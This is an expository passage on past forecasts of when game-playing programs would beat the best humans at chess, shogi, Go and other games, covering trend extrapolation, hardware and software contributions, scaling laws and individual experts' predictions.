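Two entries were not forecasts, because Connect Four and qubic had already been solved, although Allis and his colleagues did not know about qubic. Of the other thirteen, seven came true, three overestimated the programs, and three are hard to score. Renju is go-moku with extra restrictions on the first player. Allis wrote in 1994 that he would now class it as solvable without the special opening rules and as grandmaster level with them, so the original entry was a compromise. He also conceded that the forecast for bridge, in which players cannot see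 each other's cards, had been somewhat optimistic.

For the four games in the table that are also among the main five, the forecast correctly put draughts and Othello ahead of chess, and Go far behind. By 1990 Othello was easy to predict, but the chess forecast was fairly bold. Allis was also specific about Go, saying that any dan rating by 2000, even an amateur one, would exceed his expectations. He expected people to stay ahead for at least a decade, "if not for much longer".

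Allis argued that chess and draughts programs lacked the patterns that experts know, but that deep search made up for most of that lack. In Go it did not, and a beginner who had played a few hundred games knew enough patterns to beat the strongest program of 1994. He concluded that the main obstacle was that programs could not gain experience, which he saw most clearly in Go and bridge. The size of the games had little to do with his reasoning. His argument is a version of the scoring measure, and it gave better guidance than the exponents did because it identified what would have to change. If programs learned to recognise patterns from experience, the argument gave no reason to expect superhuman results in Go to come long after those in shogi.

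The survey by van den Herik and colleagues included a second set of forecasts, made in 2000 for 2010. Hsu's slides reproduce them.

| Game | Forecast for 2010 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Awari | Solved | Right, 2002 |
| Draughts | Solved | Right, 2007 |
| Othello | Solved | Thirteen years late, 2023 as reported |
| Chess | Above champion | Right |
| Scrabble | Above champion | Right |
| 10×10 draughts | Above champion | Too high, judging by the 2012 match |
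| Backgammon | Above champion | No decisive match |
| Lines of Action | Above champion | No decisive match |
| Chinese chess | Level with champion | Close; professional 7 dan from 2007 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | Level with champion | No decisive match |
| Hex | Level with champion | No decisive match |
| Amazons | Level with champion | No decisive match |
| Shogi | Grandmaster | Right, on Hsu's definition |
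| Bridge | Grandmaster | No decisive match |
| Go | Amateur | Right; amateur 1 dan in 2010 |

Six of these forecasts came true, and two were too high. The remaining seven are hard to score because nobody arranged a match to test the programs' playing strength. Several of the correct forecasts were easy to make. Schaeffer already rated Scrabble programs above the best people in 2001, and chess programs needed only to keep improving.

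The forecast for Othello was the least accurate. Allis had explained in 1994 why the game was very unlikely to be solved soon. The board fills up as play goes on, so a programmer cannot build a manageable table of endings as in draughts, and no sudden win cuts the search short as in go-moku. The later forecast did not account for these objections, and Othello was not solved until 2023.

Both sets put Go last among the main games, and experts kept to that view. In a 2004 editorial in the *ICGA Journal*, Van den Herik expected slow progress in chess, Chinese chess, shogi and Go to continue until at least 2010, "and for Go even longer". The forecast was correct, but it did not include Go abruptly catching up with shogi. According to the 2015 edition of Hsu's slides, dated 22 October, Go had seen no major breakthrough since 2012. AlphaGo played its private match against Fan Hui that same month.

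### Games proposed as hard for computers

Two inventors staked money on their views of how hard games would be for computers. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed Arimaa after Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. Arimaa uses an ordinary chess set, but a turn consists of up to four steps, so a player typically has about 17,000 options. Syed offered a prize, initially $10,000, to the first program on ordinary hardware to win a match against each of three top human players by 2020.

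At the end of 2014, Regan wrote that people were "still comfortably defending" the prize, which was by then worth $12,000 and had six years left to run. In April 2015 the program Sharp won it, taking seven of nine games. David Wu, who later created KataGo, wrote Sharp.

Arimaa's branching factor is about seventy times that of Go, yet humans lost to a program at Arimaa eleven months before AlphaGo beat Lee. This is the strongest counterexample to the branching factor as a predictor. Many of the 17,000 options on a turn are different combinations of the same few useful steps, and a program that has learned which steps matter can skip most of the options. The human standard was also lower. Arimaa had existed for only about a dozen years, and its few serious players had neither a professional league nor centuries of theory. Mérő's depth would probably be small for such a game, although nobody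 seems to have measured it. On this view, a game is hard for programs to win partly because many people have spent a long time getting good at it.

Christian Freeling made a narrower bet on Havannah, a game he had invented. Players place stones on a hexagonal board and win by completing a ring or by connecting two corners or three sides. In 2002 he offered €1,000 to anyone whose program could, by 2012, beat him in at least one game out of ten on a board with ten cells to a side. He lost the bet to programs using Monte Carlo tree search in October 2012, shortly before it expired.

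The terms made the bet harder for Freeling than it may sound, because a player who wins 90% of games against a program still has a 65% chance of losing at least one of ten. The result shows that programs had become serious opponents, but not that they were better than Freeling, let alone every human. As a forecast, though, his ten years was only just too long, while Syed's deadline was more than five years too long.

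### Effort, money and hardware

The order could also reflect how much work people put into each game. Chinese chess is the best comparison, since its rules and size (10⁴⁸ positions and a game-tree complexity of 10¹⁵⁰) are similar to those of chess, and programmers used the same methods for both. Its programs still lagged, and Allis thought this was mainly because people had put less work into them. The same may be true of 10×10 draughts. Its strongest program in 1994 was Truus, which Stef Keetman wrote alone and which ranked around 40th in the world. At the time, IBM was paying a team to build special chips for chess.

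A late start could explain why shogi programs reached the top level after chess programs did. Takenobu Takizawa's *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004* dates the first shogi program, which Takizawa wrote, to 1974. Chess had a program that could play a full game in 1957, according to Thompson and colleagues. Chess programs thus took 40 years to beat the champion and shogi programs took 41 years to catch up with the top professionals, although shogi has a much larger game tree. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the number of years doesn't measure how many people were working on the programs.

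Go fits this account less well. The first Go programs date from the late 1960s, before the first shogi programs. Allis considered and rejected the idea that neglect had held Go programs back. 5 dan players had written the two leading programs, and sponsors offered large prizes, but the programs reached only 8 to 10 kyu, the level of a weak club player. However, prize money is a poor substitute for a salaried team, and no salaried team on the scale of AlphaGo's worked on Go until the 2010s.

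Hardware complicates the comparison further. Thompson and colleagues find that ten times as much computing power is associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. If each improvement took more computing power in a larger game, the gain in Go should be much smaller. They also estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. At 246 points per factor of ten, that corresponds to about 950 points, enough to separate a champion from a good amateur. But computing power and software improved over the same decades, so a correlation across programs cannot fully separate their effects.

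The effort spent on a game also depends on its difficulty, because researchers choose which games to work on. Plaat recalls that researchers' attention moved from chess to Go after Deep Blue's win. If researchers generally begin with games that look manageable and move on once their programs have won, effort and complexity will predict the same order, and the dates alone will not be enough to distinguish the two explanations.

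Separating the effects of effort and difficulty would take games that match on one and differ on the other. Chinese chess and 10×10 draughts come close, and both suggest that effort mattered more. Go in the early 1990s suggests that difficulty did, at least for the methods of that time. AlphaZero beat the leading programs in chess, shogi and Go with nearly the same procedure, in results reported in a single paper. With the method held fixed, the twenty-year gap between chess and Go disappeared. The comparison isn't clean, because DeepMind had developed the method on Go first.

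A better experiment would train one general program on dozens of games, including obscure ones, and record how much computing it needed to surpass the best human player at each. If complexity determines the order in which games fall to programs, larger games should need more computing. But if the order depends on how much effort people have put into programming each game, many neglected games should need little computing, whatever their size.

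Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 personal computer. If so, better software alone could have brought the chess result forward by three years, to the year Chinook took the draughts title.

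## Trends in playing strength and the dates they implied

To add dates to a ranking of games, a forecaster can measure how fast programs have been improving and assume they will continue at that rate until they match the best humans. This is called trend extrapolation, and the crossover date is when the extended trend meets the human level. Chess and Go both have long enough records to try this. In Go, two people who assumed much the same progress got dates nine years apart.

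### From a rate to a date

The forecaster needs a measure of strength that covers both programs and people, such as Elo rating or handicap stones. Past results on that measure give a rate of improvement, r, in points per year. If the best program stands at P in the year t₀, and the best human at H, the crossover date is

T = t₀ + (H − P) / r

In 1984, the leading chess program on the Swedish list was rated 1631, which is 1,220 points below the human level if that is taken as Kasparov's later peak of 2851. The human record has risen by only 31 points since that peak, so treating the human level as fixed makes little difference here. Several people have estimated how fast chess programs improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collects some of their figures, including one that L. Stephen Coles calculated in 1994 from the best programs since 1960.

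| Points a year | Basis of the rate | Crossover date, starting from 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | Thompson and colleagues, programs of 1957 to 2019 | 2016 |
| 40 | Coles, best programs of 1960 to 1994 | 2014 |
| 50 | Grace, Swedish list of 1985 to 2007 | 2008 |
| 58 | Swedish list of 1984 to 2006 | 2005 |

Programs on the Swedish list passed the best humans in 2005 or 2006. The dates in the last two rows are close, but they are based on results from the years they are supposed to predict. Coles's rate is the only one in the table that was available before programs passed humans, and the date it implies is off by eight or nine years.

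A forecaster should also state the error. If g is the likely error in the gap and s the likely error in the rate, and the two are independent, the error in the date is roughly

(1/r) × √(g² + (T − t₀)² × s²)

If the gap of 1,220 points is uncertain by 100 points and the rate of 50 points a year by 8, the date is uncertain by about four and a half years, mostly because a small error in the rate adds up over 24 years. For a program only 300 points short of the champion, the same errors give about two years. Extrapolation therefore works best when the crossing is near. The formula also uses the old rate for future years, which leaves out the chance that someone finds a better method or pays for a much bigger machine.

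### The chess ratings

AI Impacts looked for breaks in the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018, using a Wikipedia list of year-end leaders that it did not verify. It assumed that Elo rose linearly and measured each jump above that trend in years of progress at the previous rate. It found no jump of ten years or more. The largest, in 2008, was equivalent to four years of progress, or about 200 to 230 points.

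That year, the Swedish testers moved some programs to new computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. Rybka 3 also replaced an earlier version of Rybka at the top of the list. The average program gained 120 points at the time, which is a fair estimate of what the new computers contributed.

About half of the jump seems to be real progress in software. The other half came from the testers' habit of keeping the same computers for years and then replacing them, which makes steady progress in hardware appear as a sudden jump. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* dismisses the whole jump as an artefact of this one list, on the grounds that similar lists don't show it. However, Grace found large jumps at about the same time in two other lists whose testers had not changed their hardware. Regan, in *The New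 Chess World Champion*, also describes a big leap in strength between the two versions of Rybka, and credits it partly to a new way of tuning the evaluation function.

The ratings look much less smooth over short periods. Between 2007 and 2012, nearly all the gain on the Swedish list came in that one jump, and at other times the top rating fell as often as it rose. A program does not get weaker with age, so the falls must come from the measurement. In 2012 the leading programs on another list each lost about 200 points at the same time, presumably because the testers changed their method. Fitting a rate to four or five years of such data could have given almost any answer.

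The 2008 jump came too late to affect the crossover date. A jump of the same size in 2000 would have brought that date forward by about four years, so a forecast from even this regular series could be wrong by roughly that much.

The choice of machine causes a larger error. The Swedish ratings cover ordinary computers, so even a perfect extrapolation of them would have put Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue eight or nine years too late.

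### Hardware and software

Forecasters need to know how much of the progress came from faster computers. Processors had been getting faster at a fairly regular pace, and a rich sponsor could buy the speed of a future desktop machine early, but nobody could guarantee a better evaluation function by a given year.

In the 1970s Ken Thompson had versions of his chess machine Belle play each other at different search depths. Grace reports that each extra ply added about 200 Elo points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. The computer chess writers David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that searching one ply deeper required about six times the speed. Together, these figures imply about 77 points for each doubling of speed. The Deep Blue team assumed a slightly lower gain of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling, to estimate how much hardware it needed to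 beat Kasparov. On that assumption, a team whose machine is 300 points below the human champion needs a machine about 32 times as fast, and the date it catches up depends mainly on when the team can build it.

The gain per doubling has since fallen. Regan wrote in 2014 that people had estimated it at 50 points ten years earlier and now estimated it at closer to 30. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* measured the decline in one program, Stockfish 8, which played matches against itself with half the thinking time, then half of that, and so on through twelve halvings.

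| Positions examined per move, before and after doubling | Elo points gained |
|---|---|
| 4,300 to 8,500 | 335 |
| 17,100 to 34,100 | 277 |
| 68,300 to 136,500 | 175 |
| 546,100 to 1,092,300 | 108 |
| 2.2 million to 4.4 million | 28 |
| 8.7 million to 17.5 million | 14 |

The individual values are rough. The last one comes from 100 games, so it could easily be wrong by 20 points, and some of the doublings left out of the table break the pattern. But the decline is much too large to be noise. It also varies between programs. The gain for Houdini 3, a 2013 program, fell below 70 points only beyond 4 million positions per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8.

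Near the level of the human champion, doubling the computation still gave Stockfish about 100 Elo points on average. If earlier programs behaved similarly, the gain per doubling shrank mostly above the human range, too late to delay programs from overtaking the champion. A forecaster in the 1990s who expected diminishing returns to stall chess programs just short of the champion would have been wrong.

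These results make it hard to separate the contributions of hardware and software. Grace attributes about half of the progress in chess to hardware but calls the estimates very noisy. Software clearly contributed a lot. On one rating list, the best program of 2013 was rated 256 points higher than the best program of 2006 with the same number of processors, a gain of about 37 points a year. But most of that gain came from a jump in 2008, so Grace warns against applying that rate to other periods.

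Thompson and colleagues seem to give hardware a far larger share. The computing power of the chess programs in their data grew by 38% a year. At their figure of 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase, that growth accounts for 34 of the 38 points gained per year. But later programs had better code as well as faster computers, and the calculation doesn't separate the two effects, so some of the 34 points must be due to software.

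The share of the gains due to hardware is not constant over the whole history, because it depends on the program used for the comparison and the level it starts from. A sixteenfold increase in speed gave Stockfish 8 about 900 points at the bottom of its range and 97 at the top.

For a forecaster, it is more useful to know how early the best software could have reached a given level of play. The Stockfish experiment, which measured the program's speed directly on old processors, moves the estimate for Kasparov's level on a personal computer from 1994 to 1997. That is still about nine years before the programs of the day reached that level on ordinary computers. Personal computers were therefore already fast enough in the year of Deep Blue's match, but nobody could have predicted from trends in processor speed when good enough software would be written.

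### One stone a year in Go

Grace estimated from several incomplete records that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. One record comes from the Ing Challenge, in which the winner of an annual computer tournament played young trainee professionals of about 6 dan at a large handicap. The handicap the programs needed fell by a little under one stone a year up to 2000, though it fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change during another three. Ratings from KGS, an online server where programs play people, are available after about 2005. Zen, a leading program, gained close to one dan a year there from 2009. Much of the evidence for the years before programs played on KGS consists of what people in computer Go remembered or believed. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go and supplied some of the estimates, warns that this evidence is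 poor.

Nick Wedd kept the fullest record of games between people and programs, and graphed it in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Each game gives a rough limit on the program's strength. At the end of 1997, for example, three Taiwanese trainees each gave 11 stones to Handtalk, then the strongest program, and one of them won. Wedd counted the trainees as amateur 6 dan, so a player who was an even match for them with 11 stones would be about 6 kyu.

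Wedd lists the weaknesses of his data frankly:

- The hardware varies enormously. Programs at an event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors in October 2015.
- The human ranks come from different national and online systems, which Wedd treats as equal although they differ considerably.
- The programs he counts as leading may have been a grade or so weaker than the best of their day.

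He also had to assume that a stone is worth the same at every level of play, that one amateur grade equals one stone, and that one professional grade equals a third of a stone. Under these assumptions, a new professional corresponds to an amateur 6⅓ dan, and a top professional, ranked 9 dan, corresponds to an amateur 9 dan.

The causes of this steady average improvement also changed. Wedd notes that faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006 because the programs had no good way to use them. Monte Carlo tree search gave them one in 2006. Grace finds that the programs that followed gained about 100 Elo points per doubling of computing in the middle of the range, and less at higher levels. With a 100-point gain, a program wins around 65% of games against the same program with half the computing. A forecaster who extended the trend of one stone a year was therefore assuming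 that new ideas would keep arriving whenever the old ones stopped producing gains.

Thompson and colleagues give a rate of 84 Elo points a year for Go, but their data extend past AlphaGo, so nobody could have used that rate to predict it. The programs' ratings also scatter widely around the fitted line. With computing power taken into account, the typical error is 396 points in Go and 180 in chess, which is nearly five years of progress at each game's yearly rate.

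### Yamashita's four years and Bostrom's ten

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend in the programs' strength and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in about four years, or around 2015. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that the program Zen had reached 6 dan in fast games by 2012 and that programs were gaining about one dan a year. He concluded that they might beat the world champion in about a decade, or around 2024. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017, so Yamashita's date was one or two years early and Bostrom's was seven or eight years late.

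The two men agreed about the speed of progress. Zen was about 5 dan on KGS in 2011, which on Wedd's scale is four stones below a top professional. At one stone a year, it would close that gap in 2015, the year Yamashita gave. Starting from 6 dan in 2012 leaves a gap of three stones and also gives 2015.

At the same rate, a forecast of a decade implies a gap of about ten steps. Counting ranks instead of stones gives ten, with one step from amateur 6 dan to 7 dan and nine more through the professional grades from 1 to 9 dan. Bostrom does not set out his calculation, so this is a guess. If he did count this way, he treated professional grades as equal in width to amateur ones, although they are only about a third as wide.

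The gap between a strong amateur and the champion is small in Go. On Wedd's scale, the entire professional ladder covers 2⅔ stones, less than three years of progress for a program that gains one stone a year. The equivalent gap in chess, from master level (2200) to Kasparov's peak, is about 650 Elo points, or 13 years at 50 points a year. People who expected Go to follow the same course could easily have assumed, wrongly, that a program at amateur 6 dan still had most of the difficult progress ahead of it.

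A narrow band also makes the forecast sensitive to small measurement errors. If a server's ranks overstate strength by one grade, a gap of three stones is really four, and the time needed to close it grows by a third. Zen earned its 6 dan rank in fast games, which probably overstated its strength, since people play much better with time to think.

Wedd's assumption that all stones are equal may also be wrong. Strong players make fewer large mistakes, so a head start of one stone probably decides more games among professionals than among beginners. Suppose a program gains 100 Elo points a year, and a stone is worth 100 points up to 6 dan but 200 above that. The program would then climb one stone a year up to 6 dan and need six years for the last three stones, which would put the crossover in 2018. The date is only illustrative, but it shows that a reasonable forecaster could have chosen a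 date between Yamashita's and Bostrom's.

The rate of improvement was also less certain than it looked. On Wedd's scale, Go programs rose from about 6 kyu in 1997 to 5 dan in 2011, a gain of ten stones in fourteen years, or about 0.7 a year. At that rate, the last four stones would take until late 2016 or early 2017. The agreement with the actual dates is partly luck, since the calculation combines a match result with a server rating. With an error of 1.5 stones in the gap and 0.3 stones a year in the rate, Yamashita's forecast would have been 2015, give or take about two years, which is accurate and much more useful than "about a decade".

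Go programs did not necessarily reach superhuman strength by following the earlier trend. There was no major breakthrough between 2012 and the summer of 2015, so anyone who repeated Yamashita's calculation that summer would probably have got a later and less accurate date. AlphaGo then appeared well above the trend.

### A straight line on one scale is a curve on another

Whether progress counts as steady depends on the scale. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a blog post of 2018 by the computer scientist Ed Felten, compares Elo with an equivalent scale on which the ratio of two ratings, instead of the difference, predicts the score. To convert a rating R, one takes

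G = 10^(R/400)

and the expected score of player A against player B becomes G_A / (G_A + G_B). The two scales always make the same predictions. But a program that gains 50 Elo points a year multiplies its G by 1.33 every year, so the straight line in Elo is exponential growth in G. The post points out that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one in this way, and back again.

A forecaster who extrapolates has to choose a scale, because "the same rate" means something different on each. A hypothetical chess program that gains 50 Elo points a year from 1984 to 1994 ends the decade with a G about 18 times its starting value, an average gain of 1.7 starting values a year. Kasparov's G is about 1,120 times that starting value. The program would match him about 650 years after 1994 if its G kept rising by that average amount each year, but 14 years after 1994 if its Elo rating kept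 rising by 50 points a year.

Felten prefers Elo because players adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the United States Chess Federation uses it to divide players into classes that are each 200 points wide. These reasons support Elo as a natural description of human skill, but the reason to use it for forecasting is that progress has been close to linear on that scale. This may be because computing power grew by a roughly constant factor each year and, within a limited range, each such increase added a similar number of Elo points. Progress would no longer be linear if either pattern failed.

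The upward trend in ratings must eventually level off, since no program can do better than perfect play. Felten considers a player who makes one mistake in every hundred moves. In games of fifty moves each, this player errs about once in two games, and so plays about half of them perfectly. Even if the player loses all the rest, it scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent, so its rating can't be more than about 200 points lower. Felten estimates from Regan's research on error rates that perfect chess would be rated around 3600, when the best programs were already at 3400 to 3500.

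In chess this ceiling lies about 750 points above the best human, so the flattening could not affect the crossover date. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) likewise notes that chess engines may keep improving long after they are strong enough to beat any person. In draughts, however, Tinsley lost so rarely that he may already have been close to the ceiling, in which case the Elo trend would have begun to flatten at about the crossover date.

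### Predicting strength from computing power

Extrapolating over time combines the effects of everything that changed from year to year. Since 2021, researchers have tried a cleaner method, in which they train many versions of one self-play program with different amounts of computing and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect their own two sides. The board's size is easy to vary, and Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Jones saved each network at many stages of training and rated the resulting 2,800 players by having them play each other. The best of them also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards, to fix the rating scale. Training took about 500 hours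 on graphics processors in total.

On every board, the best rating for a given amount of compute stays near random play at first, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and levels off at perfect play. In the linear range, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points. Doubling it adds 150, enough for a 70% score, which Jones rounds to two wins in three.

Jones offers a simple model that gives this two-thirds win rate. Each player draws one random number for each unit of compute it has, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute draws two thirds of all the numbers, so it wins two thirds of the time. Training may collect strategies in a similar way, though for now Jones calls the match between the model and the results serendipity.

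The most useful result for forecasting is that each extra row and column multiplies the computing needed for perfect play by about seven. When Jones fitted the curves to the smaller boards alone, they predicted the results on the larger ones well, and the error shrank quickly with each board added. There were no sudden spikes at any size. Perfect play on a 9-by-9 board took just under three hours of training on one graphics card. At a factor of seven per step, an 11-by-11 board, a common size for human play, would take about six days, though Jones did not test boards that large.

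The same slope does not hold in every game. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game of five in a row in which players also rotate parts of the board. They too found a straight line in Elo. Written in terms of playing strength, which is the G of Felten's scale, it becomes a power law:

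G ∝ C^α

where C is the computing used in training. The slope in Elo is 400 × α points for every factor of ten. In both games α is 0.55, which gives 220 points, while Jones's data for Hex correspond to an α of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros don't know why the numbers differ so much. The kind of network may be responsible, or the games themselves.

A forecaster therefore can't measure the slope in one game and apply it to another. Neumann and Gros compared their results from two small games with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. If the law they found also held for Go, chess and shogi, those programs should have had networks up to a hundred times larger for the computing they used. They caution that the law may not hold there, because the larger games differ in many ways and DeepMind used another type of network.

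In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier studies, including these two, for fitting laws without properly testing their predictions. This is a little unfair to Jones, who tested predictions on larger boards, though not with more computing on the same board. Zheng and colleagues used two single-player video games and gave each program an Elo rating by comparing its scores with those of other programs on the same levels. They could predict the ratings for runs with up to a hundred times more computing, but not the average game score, because it rises in uneven steps as a program learns. That supports using Elo for extrapolation even outside board games. However, they argue that not every environment will have a scaling law, since in one of their two games the best network size did not grow steadily with computing.

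*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that a team can use these laws to work out in advance how much computing a desired playing strength will take. An outsider who wants to predict the date of a superhuman result also needs to know where the best humans stand on the scale and when somebody will pay for the training. Jones set the zero of the Hex ratings at perfect play and did not rate any people, so the curves alone do not show how much computing it takes to beat the best human player. The timing of the training can matter even more. According to Jones, programs passed human level on large Hex boards only in 2020, three years after AlphaZero had done so in chess, shogi and Go.

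## What individual experts predicted

Few of the people who forecast superhuman play calculated a crossover date. Most were players or programmers who named a year, sometimes because a journalist asked and sometimes with money at stake. The error of such a forecast is the year named minus the year of the event, so an error of −30 means the forecaster expected the event thirty years too soon. A forecast that only sets a deadline, such as "within five years", is right if the event happens before then.

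### Chess

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many early predictions to their original texts and found that people often exaggerate them in retelling. For example, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. His chess forecast can be judged as stated because it specifies an event and a deadline.

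When Simon made his prediction in 1957, he had no record of improvement to extrapolate, because the first program that could play a full game of chess appeared that same year. Many early researchers believed that great chess and other intellectual work relied on the same few principles, so they expected progress on thinking in general to produce strong chess programs.

Early chess programs also used a method that worked poorly. Hitoshi Matsubara, a Japanese AI researcher who began writing shogi programs in 1977, writes in *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋*, an article on the Akara 2010 match, that these programs imitated people by considering only a few promising moves, which often did not include the best one. He says steady progress began in the 1970s, when programmers switched to examining every legal move. Simon's ten-year deadline had already passed by then.

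The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in 1965. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) credits him with correctly predicting that decent chess computers were still a long way off, although he had no background in AI. Matsubara's lecture slides *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるか* (2015) attribute a much stronger claim to him, that a computer would never beat the world champion. Whether Dreyfus forecast chess well depends on which account is accurate.

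In 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, bet £500, more than half his yearly salary, that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years. He won the bet. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, Levy says that John McCarthy and Donald Michie, two leading AI researchers, took the bet. Regan names Allen Newell instead, but only in passing. Levy's account is better evidence because he made the bet himself.

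Levy won a second bet, covering another five years, against the computing author Dan McCracken. He finally lost a match to a program in 1989, when Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat him 4–0. McCarthy and Michie were therefore eleven years too early, if they bet at even odds because they thought a computer would probably win by 1978.

Levy was much easier to beat than the world champion. Regan gives Levy's 1971 rating as 2380, which is 471 points below Kasparov's peak. At 40 to 50 points a year, a program that had just matched Levy would need nine to twelve years to catch Kasparov. Kasparov lost eight years after Levy did, but Deep Thought's 4–0 win over Levy in 1989 suggests that it was already well ahead of him.

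By about 1980, some forecasters were too cautious. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, later recalled a discussion among participants at a world computer chess championship about when a program would beat the human world champion. He remembered everyone else's predictions as far too optimistic. He predicted 2011, which was fourteen years after it happened.

Levy did much better. After his second bet he published an article, "When will brute force programs beat Kasparov?" ("brute force" means searching every legal move as deeply as the hardware allows). By his own account, the article gave 1997 as the first year a program would beat a reigning champion in a match. Levy reported this success almost twenty years after the event, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that people tend to misremember their old predictions as correct. But a published article is easier to check than a memory,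 and the title at least shows what he was trying to predict.

Kasparov was less accurate. In January 1988 a reporter in Paris asked whether a computer could beat a grandmaster in a tournament before 2000. Kasparov said it could not, and offered to advise any grandmaster who had trouble with computers. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen that November.

Two forecasts from 1990 relied explicitly on rates of progress. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed that chess programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best humans were not improving, and predicted that programs would overtake them in 1998. Deep Thought's builders wrote in *Scientific American* that their next machine would examine a billion positions a second and might beat the world champion as early as 1992.

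They were five years too early, mainly because the machine took longer to build than they had hoped. Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second, according to Matsubara's slides. The team's figure was 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, so a machine that examined a billion would have been about 630 points stronger. Deep Blue examined 200 million in 1997, which is worth about 490 points at the same rate, and it also had a better evaluation function. The team therefore needed less speed than it had planned for, but took seven years to reach it.

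### Shogi

For its 1996 yearbook, the Japan Shogi Association asked professionals when a computer would beat a professional player. Kunio Yonenaga, a former Meijin, said it would never happen. Hifumi Kato, another former Meijin, did not expect it either, and Kazuo Manabe thought professionals were safe for a hundred years. Toshiyuki Moriuchi said 2010. Yoshiharu Habu, who had just become the first player to hold all seven major titles at once, said 2015.

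Programs had only recently reached amateur dan strength when Moriuchi and Habu made their predictions, yet both came close. How close they came depends on which win counts. Akara 2010 beat Ichiyo Shimizu in October 2010, but women's professionals in shogi belong to a separate system. In January 2012 Bonkras beat Yonenaga himself, who had by then retired from competition. In March 2013 Ponanza beat Shinichi Sato, the first active player from the main professional ranks to lose a public match game to a program.

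The last standard fits the question best, and by it Moriuchi was three years too early and Habu two years too late. Habu's answer is exactly right only when measured against the Information Processing Society of Japan's 2015 judgment that programs had caught up with the top professionals, but the yearbook's question was not about that.

The professionals' actions suggest that they took programs more seriously over time. In September 2005 the program TACOS reached a winning position against a 5 dan professional before losing. The next month the association banned its members from playing computers in public without permission. Matsubara thinks the association had recognised that the games were becoming close.

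Programmers' own forecasts shaped the schedule of matches against professionals. Matsubara, who was on the board of the Information Processing Society in 2007, recalls deciding over drinks with two colleagues that a determined effort could beat a top professional by 2010, the society's fiftieth anniversary. The society adopted the idea in 2008, with a plan to play a women's professional in early 2009, a male professional that autumn and a top player, preferably Habu, in 2010.

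A likely sponsor then withdrew, the financial crisis made it impossible to find another, and only the match against Shimizu took place. The plan was seven years too early, since Ponanza did not beat the Meijin until 2017. It is unclear how much of this error came from overrating the programs, because the matches that would have tested them never happened.

After Shimizu's defeat, Matsubara predicted that programs would be able to beat a top professional by 2015 at the latest. He noted that they had improved by roughly one amateur dan every two years since the mid-1990s. He was right if the society's 2015 judgement was correct, but two years early if the test is a public win over the Meijin.

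In May 2015 Matsubara told an audience that a program playing at full strength could already win a series against Habu. Professionals had just beaten programs 3–2 in that spring's Denosen, but Matsubara considered the contest a handicap match in the professionals' favour. The rules had fixed each program months in advance, limited it to one personal computer and let its opponent practise against it. One program lost by breaking the rules of play, and another lost after its opponent steered it into an error that its author knew about but was not allowed to fix.

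The 2017 match was a fairer test. In the lecture *人工知能について思うこと*, the professional Kazuki Kimura says the Meijin had five hours for the game and then a minute per move, enough for a human to play at full strength.

When reporters asked about Akara's chances against Shimizu, Matsubara told them 95%. He admits that he privately thought it was about 75%, but felt he should sound confident as leader of the computer side.

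### Go before 2012

The most pessimistic well-known Go forecast appeared in *The New York Times* in July 1997, two months after Kasparov's defeat. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton who played Go, said that it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat humans. His estimate was about eighty years too late. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of learning. This was true of the programs in 1997, but it didn't show how fast they would improve.

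Levy's record in Go was mixed. He correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994, and afterwards he predicted a program of world champion strength around 2035. In HuffPost UK he gives two reasons. Go has a very large number of possible moves, and strong players often cannot explain why one position is better than another, except by saying that a side has "better shape". He could not see how programmers would make rapid progress without extracting this knowledge from experts.

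AlphaGo's network learned from the moves of strong players, so the players did not need to be able to explain them. Levy's predicted date was 18 or 19 years too late. He conceded his mistake after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, before the match against Lee Sedol. He wrote that he had not considered that Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, would decide to work on Go.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, took the opposite view in "Cracking Go", published in *IEEE Spectrum* in October 2007. He predicted that engineers could build a machine of world champion strength within ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee within nine years and Ke Jie within ten.

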